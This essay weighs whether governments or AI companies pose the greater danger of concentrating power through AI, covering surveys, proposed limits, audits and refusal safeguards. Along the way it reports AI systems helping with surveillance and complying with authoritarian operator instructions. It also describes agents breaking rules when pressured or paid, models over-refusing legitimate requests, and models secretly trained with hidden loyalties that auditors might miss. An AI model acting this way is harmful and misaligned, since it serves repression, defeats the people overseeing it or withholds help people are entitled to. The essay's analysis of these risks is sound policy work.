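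Amodei benefits if people fear governments more than firms like his, and he was already in dispute with the Defense Department when he wrote the essay. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* more usefully criticizes him for treating the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him chose to race. Governments mostly use AI built by companies, so some of the danger he attributes to states begins with companies. He still seems right to rank China first, because it combines advanced AI with a government that already uses it for repression.

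### The case against companies

People who fear companies more usually have democracies in mind, where citizens choose their government but nobody outside an AI company chooses its leader. In an interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up running these firms. He was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power they had gathered, "almost by accident".

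Companies also operate across borders. A decision in California can change what a teacher in Kenya or a soldier in Ukraine can do, though neither can vote there. Constitutions restrain companies less than they restrain governments, too. The First and Fourth Amendments limit what the US government may do about speech and searches but generally do not apply to private firms, so a social network can ban someone for an opinion that American police could not punish.

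The first of these arguments holds only when companies are compared with democracies, because people living under the worst governments did not elect those governments either. The second applies to states as well. Ukrainians have no vote in the United States, yet officials told Reuters that the order to limit their Starshield satellite links in October 2026 came from inside the White House. A company operating in 50 countries must also obey 50 sets of laws, unless it is powerful enough to ignore some of them.

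The constitutional argument is the strongest. It makes sense to restrain governments more tightly than companies when only governments can lock people up. But if a company's AI came to decide who could work, travel or see a doctor, the company would have power much closer to a state's while still being subject to the rules for an ordinary business. In his January essay, Amodei similarly doubts that ordinary corporate governance, designed to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can cope with AI companies.

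### The case against concentration

80,000 Hours argues that the main danger is a very small number of people controlling the most powerful AI, whether they run a government, a company or a mixture of the two. Today no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. AI could change that if one developer pulled far ahead, or if a small group with an AI workforce took over existing institutions.

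The article gives several reasons to expect a bad result. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and secure rulers have no need to keep their promises. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians. Even kind rulers would impose their moral blind spots on everyone, as the Romans or Victorians would have done if their views had become permanent policy. The harm would be hard to undo, because strikes and uprisings achieve little when machines do the work and the fighting.

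80,000 Hours also gives arguments for the other side. A sole developer would have no competitors to race against, so it might take more care over safety. One dominant country would have no rival to fight a great-power war with. A ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to silence critics. This last argument is doubtful. Caplan writes that the totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to remake human behaviour, so a ruler with that aim may not stop once his power is secure.

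By June 2026, Amodei was putting more weight on the concentration of power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and wants checks on both. This is consistent with his January ranking, since he can distrust both and still distrust one of them more. The conclusion also suits him, because a rule that nobody should have full control would leave Anthropic owning its models. But he also proposes letting the government block the release of models that pose certain serious risks, which would limit his own company.

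This position gives little help when a measure shifts power from one side to the other. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

### How the ranking depends on the numbers

With invented numbers, one can see why reasonable people disagree. If p is the chance of a tyranny and d the number of years it would last, then

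expected years of harm = p × d

If state tyranny has a 5% chance of occurring and would last 100 years, while corporate tyranny has a 10% chance and would last 20, the expected duration is 5 years for state tyranny and 2 for corporate tyranny. State power would then be the greater danger, even though state tyranny is half as likely.

| Assumption about corporate rule | State risk | Corporate risk | Greater danger |
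|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 20 years | 5 | 2 | State |
| Lasts 50 years | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| Lasts 100 years | 5 | 10 | Company |
| Lasts 100 years, but each year is half as bad | 5 | 5 | Equal |

The figure of 20 years assumes that a company would find it harder than a government to keep power. That may be wrong, because a company that seized a country would also gain its army and prisons. If q is the chance that it then lasts 100 years instead of 20, its expected rule is 20 + 80q years, and the corporate risk is larger if q exceeds 37.5%.

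Caplan's guess shows how much duration matters. A 5% chance of at least 1,000 years comes to at least 50 expected years, ten times the state risk in the example. (He allows 1,000 years for such a government to appear, so his figure says little about this century.)

Whether oversight of AI companies is worthwhile can depend on how long each kind of tyranny would last. Suppose a new regulator cuts the chance of corporate tyranny from 10% to 5% but gives officials enough extra power to raise the chance of state tyranny from 5% to 7%. Suppose also that state tyranny would last 100 years. If corporate tyranny would last 20 years, the regulator raises the expected years of tyranny from 7 to 8. If it would last 100 years, the regulator lowers them from 15 to 12. People who disagree about regulating AI may therefore be disagreeing about how long each kind of tyranny would last.

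### An elected government automates its police

Once machines can make arrests, a fairly elected government with working courts could replace most of its police officers with them, and crime might fall.

The case against the state fits this example well, because the machines will still be there after the next election and a worse government could inherit them. Amodei worries that machines would obey unlawful orders, and in his June essay he says he would like to ban fully autonomous weapons in both law enforcement and domestic military operations. The case against companies is weaker here, because it usually rests on the fact that nobody elected the people in charge, and in this example voters did. The only corporate power left to object to is the supplier's, which matters a great deal if the supplier can still update the machines or switch them off.

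A critic of concentration would judge the danger by how many people must agree before all of a country's police robots act together. The United States has roughly 18,000 separate law enforcement agencies. If each controlled its own robots, a president who wanted to use them against voters would have to win over thousands of sheriffs, mayors and police chiefs. If one federal centre commanded all the robots, or one company supplied their software, the president might need only a few people. Two countries with the same number of police robots could therefore face very different levels of danger, and asking only whether the state or a company holds power would miss that difference.

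### A company provides most public services

Now imagine that one company runs a country's clinics, schools, benefit payments and identity checks, while an elected government keeps the police and courts.

The libertarian argument is weakest in this case. The company cannot imprison anyone, but a patient has no other clinic to go to, and taxes pay for the service whether she likes it or not. Mises Wire draws a sharp distinction between the state and the rest of society, but this company has features of both.

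The case against companies is much stronger. A government can cancel a company's contract to run clinics only if someone else can take over immediately. If the company also paid most of the taxes, the government could become even more dependent on it and would have less reason to listen to anyone else. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by the 2030s, and a president tries to block a merger between two of them. A council on which one of the companies holds seats produces economic models that predict collapse, and the proposal to block the merger is quietly dropped.

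Something similar has happened on a small scale. In the 1880s George Pullman's railway carriage company built a town near Chicago and owned its houses, shops and church. In 1894, after the company cut wages but not rents, its workers went on strike, and federal troops helped to defeat them. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town. The state had first helped the company by force and then took away much of its power, which it could do because Illinois did not depend on Pullman. A country whose schools and hospitals all ran on one company's AI would find that harder to do.

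### Whom do Americans trust with AI?

Americans largely distrust both the government and companies on AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Regulating AI and developing it are different jobs, so the gap does not necessarily mean that people consider companies safer.

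Party loyalty also affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans between 2024 and 2026, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. Many people were apparently judging the government in office at the time rather than state power in general.

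*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026 that asked the same question about governments and companies, namely whether each could be trusted "to use AI responsibly". Subtracting the share who said no from the share who said yes gives −14 for AI companies, −16 for law enforcement, −18 for large technology companies, −22 for state and local government and −28 for the federal government. The gap between AI companies and law enforcement is too small to mean much, but the federal government did clearly worse than AI companies. Distrust of AI in general also grew, with the share who said they trusted it "not at all" rising from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

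People seem less willing to let company leaders make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whom Americans trust to make those decisions. Independent scientists had the trust of 54% ("a lot" or "some"), compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% did not trust them at all. But people who used AI several times a day trusted chief executives more than Congress, by 44% to 34%.

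The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave pollsters a more concrete question to ask. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. In the poll, 53% thought tech companies should be able to rule out uses "like domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons", while 29% said the military must have full access.

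Support was lower when pollsters did not name such alarming uses. YouGov (2026) found in March that 44% thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them any way it wants. Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 42% of voters said that a company that does not want the military to use its software "for certain purposes" should have the right to decide.

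These answers are consistent with the low trust in chief executives, because someone can support Anthropic's right to refuse without wanting Amodei to run anything else. They may not hold outside the United States. Laughlin reports that trust in ChatGPT exceeds distrust by about 73 percentage points in India and 80 in Nigeria, compared with 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada.

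## Which limits restrain governments, and which restrain companies?

Someone who distrusts both governments and AI companies would want limits on both. But most proposals restrain one more than the other, and some give new power to whoever enforces them.

### Banning particular uses

In his June essay, Amodei proposes letting armies use fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies but banning both police and soldiers from using them at home. Under that ban, a government that wanted to fire on a crowd would still need people willing to do it.

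But the army would own the weapons anyway, and a president could order it to use them at home. Amodei therefore also wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders and legislation. Judges or a legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the machines to seek out legitimate oversight. Anyone who stole an off switch, though, could disarm the country.

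A similar American ban, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, generally keeps soldiers out of police work. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken it by using troops in Los Angeles. The ruling came nearly three months after the troops arrived, when most had already left, and the government appealed. A coup would be over long before such a ruling, and that is a good reason to have an off switch as well as a law.

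Amodei would also stop government agencies from buying data about Americans in bulk, which lets them obtain it without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict them. These measures restrain agencies much more than companies, since brokers can still collect the data and sell it to private buyers.

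Some limits may not cover camera networks that police pay for directly. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) argues that the law was not ready when Flock built a system that can track dissenters. A limit on how long companies may keep records would restrain both governments and companies, because neither could use deleted records.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using only a profile of someone to predict whether they will commit a crime, scraping photographs indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent attack, and they normally need approval from a court or another independent authority.

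However, the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. A government that calls its opponents a threat to national security might therefore escape the bans. The Act also restrains companies more firmly than the police, because companies that break the bans face fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover, while each country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined at all.

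In 2025, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Critics said this broke the Act, although its ban covers live identification, not later searches of recorded footage. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later announced that they would not punish participants, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

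### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Bans work only if officials obey them or someone can force them to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building the limit into AI agents, which would serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as the constitution and the core of criminal law. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

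Fear of prison or a lawsuit restrains human officials but can't restrain software. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyes are permanently damaged. He could sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't legally a person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

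O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make governments test AI agents before using them in places like prisons, police forces and armies, and reject any that don't reliably follow the law. They also suggest courts could cancel official orders that came from an AI henchman. They are sceptical of banning government AI altogether, partly because officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise the systems companies build.

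Some developers already publish rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials who have stopped would-be dictators by refusing to cooperate. OpenAI's Model Spec has ruled out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance since 2025. Forethought recommends such rules and adds that models used for AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties into their successors.

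A published rule is only useful if the model follows it. Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully cover some of its specialised models, and Claude helped the consultant in Mali build a system for monitoring the country's phones. ChatGPT also gave substantial help with 33 (60%) of the 55 plain requests for surveillance help that Hussain and Vincent (2026) made in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* The requests weren't a representative sample, and some could have had innocent purposes, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT would help secret police.

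An operator's instructions can also weaken a model's restraint. *AuAu* (2026), a test of how far language models support authoritarian attitudes, found that only two of 17 models resisted when the operator simply told them to be authoritarian. A government that deploys a model usually writes those instructions itself.

Threatening AI agents with penalties may not help either. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. All of them often broke rules when managers demanded it or there was money to be made. Stating the penalty could make violations more likely, because a model might decide that breaking the rule was worth the fine. This supports O'Keefe and colleagues' view that an agent should treat the law as binding and not merely as a list of costs.

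Models can also obey authority too readily. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They usually engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience, but often refused anyway. One test case was a journalist living under authoritarian censorship. Many others concerned landlords, employers or schools, so the figure doesn't measure how models treat dissidents, but a developer who trains a model to respect rules may still end up helping a censor.

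### Who decides what is lawful?

Anyone who trains a model to refuse requests gains some power over the people who rely on it. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was partly about this power, and a company whose politics the Pentagon liked would have just as much of it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate standard than a developer's own values. They cite the criticism Google faced in 2024, when its Gemini model drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Voters did not choose the values behind that mistake, but they elect the people who make laws, and courts can settle disagreements about what a law means. A developer that trains a model to follow the law has less freedom to impose its own views. But it can still train the model to misread the law or secretly obey a particular person or group, so someone outside the company would have to inspect the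 training.

The argument also depends on the country, because O'Keefe and colleagues base their claim on how republics make laws. Where a ruler makes the laws alone, a law-following machine would enforce them more faithfully than a reluctant policeman would.

Even in a democracy, someone has to interpret the law before a court does. The machine could predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance that its user could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. But many legal questions about presidential power never reach a court. The president can also give the executive branch binding interpretations of the law, and it is unclear whether Congress could require the government's AI to disobey them. If the machines defer to the president's lawyers, they offer little protection against the president. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if the machines instead follow any court ruling immediately,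 a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government machine in the country, but do not solve the problem.

Human officials interpret the law differently, so some usually resist an illegal order. If each of 1,000 officers has a 30% chance of refusing one, about 300 will refuse. If 1,000 machines all run the same model, which has a 30% chance of refusing, there is a 70% chance that none of them will refuse.

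### Audits, boards and competition law

Amodei wants to restrain companies by having qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI research that speeds up these other dangers. A government agency or private auditors under government inspection could run the tests, as long as the government could block a model that failed.

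His list does not explicitly include a model's secret loyalty to the head of the company that built it. Auditors testing for loss of control might find such a loyalty, but only if they looked in the right place, such as the training data. Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and wants security strong enough to stop the company's own executives from tampering.

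Independent boards are meant to restrain executives from inside the company. Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body designed to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. The best-known test of such a structure came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it needed the staff and Microsoft to accept the decision. A company that had automated most of its work might depend less on its staff, but a determined chief executive could then ignore them too.

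Competition law can block mergers, make a company share what its rivals need, or break it up. It has worked against very powerful companies, but slowly. The American government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company was broken up ten years later. A leading AI company could gain a decisive advantage in far less time. Governments can also enforce competition law selectively. For example, a president who wanted a company's help with surveillance could offer to drop a case against it.

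### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an agreement on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised to stop their AI from hacking systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether the AI does what its designers intended.

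That standard might not catch a secret loyalty. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to obey him in a crisis, the model would be doing what its designer intended.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four voluntary layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

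The promises originally had no dates, but in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "aims" to have an independent committee of its board meet by that date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

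It is too early to judge the accord by its results, but an earlier set of promises suggests that such arrangements are fragile. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Biden built an executive order on these commitments, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

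The accord restrains companies a little and the government hardly at all, because it covers the companies' conduct and not how officials use AI. It may even bring the two closer together. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines, had negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the September meeting, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. None of this proves a corrupt bargain, but a regulator independent of both the president and the companies would be easier to trust.

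### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies, and that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to betray or abandon the army. Whether it also makes repression harder depends on how many of those companies a ruler needs to carry it out.

Suppose five companies decide independently whether their systems will carry out an order. Each system refuses a repressive order either 50% or 80% of the time, and wrongly refuses a lawful one 5% of the time. The table compares these companies with a single supplier whose system refuses at the same rates.

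| Systems that must obey | Repressive order succeeds if each refuses 50% of the time | Repressive order succeeds if each refuses 80% of the time | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 97% | 67% | Almost never |
| At least three of five | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| All five | 3% | 0.03% | 23% |

If the five companies sell interchangeable surveillance software, the government needs only one of them, so having more suppliers makes it easier to find a willing one. If each company supplies a fifth of the army's drones and a ruler needs most of them, having several suppliers makes repression less likely to succeed only when each system is more likely to refuse than to obey. If each supplies a part that the others can't work without, almost every repressive order would fail, but so would many lawful ones.

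The numbers are also valid only if the systems make mistakes independently. Companies that train on similar data and copy one another's rules may build models that all refuse or all obey. A government can also stop buying from a company whose systems refuse too often.

### Open models and equal access

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission. This weakens the developer's control over users, because the developer can't cut them off or quietly change the model they rely on. A small newspaper could use an open model to search leaked documents without telling an AI company what it was investigating.

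A government can likewise run a model on its own computers, as Mali's does for phone surveillance. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing requests, so releasing a model openly makes its built-in refusals less effective. Open models therefore restrain companies, but they also let governments avoid the restraints that companies impose. Running them still requires chips and electricity, which a government can usually afford more easily than its critics can.

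Amodei proposes a more limited way to share AI. If a government agency used AI to act against someone, that person would have a right to AI at least as capable. A shopkeeper facing a tax investigation could use it to check the agency's reasoning and prepare a defence. AI companies, including his own, would presumably profit from supplying both sides.

Nobody seems to have tried giving people a right to help from AI yet, but the right to a lawyer is a useful comparison. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled that states must provide lawyers for people who face serious criminal charges and can't afford one. Since then, public defenders have often had far too many cases. AI would be cheaper to provide than lawyers, so it might avoid that problem. It would still be useless to someone who didn't know the government was watching her, or who was locked up without a hearing.

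### Combining the limits

A regulator that can block any AI model it considers dangerous can restrain a company that is building a private army. Under a repressive government, the same regulator could threaten a company that refused to help with surveillance. Taking that power away would protect the company's right to refuse, but the public would have less control over everything else the company did.

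One way to reduce both risks is to give the regulator strong powers over a short list of dangers. Amodei would let it block models only for his four kinds of risk and would add protections against political favouritism. Companies could appeal to a court and could still refuse to sell to the government. Such a regulator could inspect a company's data centre but not order the company to monitor protesters. However, courts have disagreed over the labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which suggests that officials and judges may read a narrow power broadly.

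The right to refuse also needs a limit. Rules could let a company turn down a contract but require it to give months of notice before withdrawing a service that an army or hospital already relies on. This would still allow refusals like Anthropic's while preventing sudden outages like Starlink's in 2022.

For armed machines, the table suggests combining several suppliers with systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. If a ruler needs three of five systems to comply and each refuses 80% of the time, a repressive order succeeds only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single supplier, and lawful orders almost never fail. The machines' software would also need protection from tampering. Requiring the supplier, the army and an inspector who answers to the courts or legislature to approve every update would prevent a president from quietly removing the refusals or a company from quietly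 adding a loyalty. It would also slow emergency repairs, which would be a serious drawback in a war.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before seizing power. It thinks they are still worth having, because some are hard for one person to remove and because leaders may not consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people should want these safeguards now, while they don't know who will be able to use AI against them.

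Most of these limits depend on courts or legislatures that a ruler can't ignore, so they offer little to people in China or Russia. For such countries, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, and require members to reject AI-powered repression. Having fewer chips could slow a government that wants to analyse everyone's messages, but it would matter less to police who already have working cameras and a list of names. The policy would also protect American AI companies from Chinese competitors, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support it.
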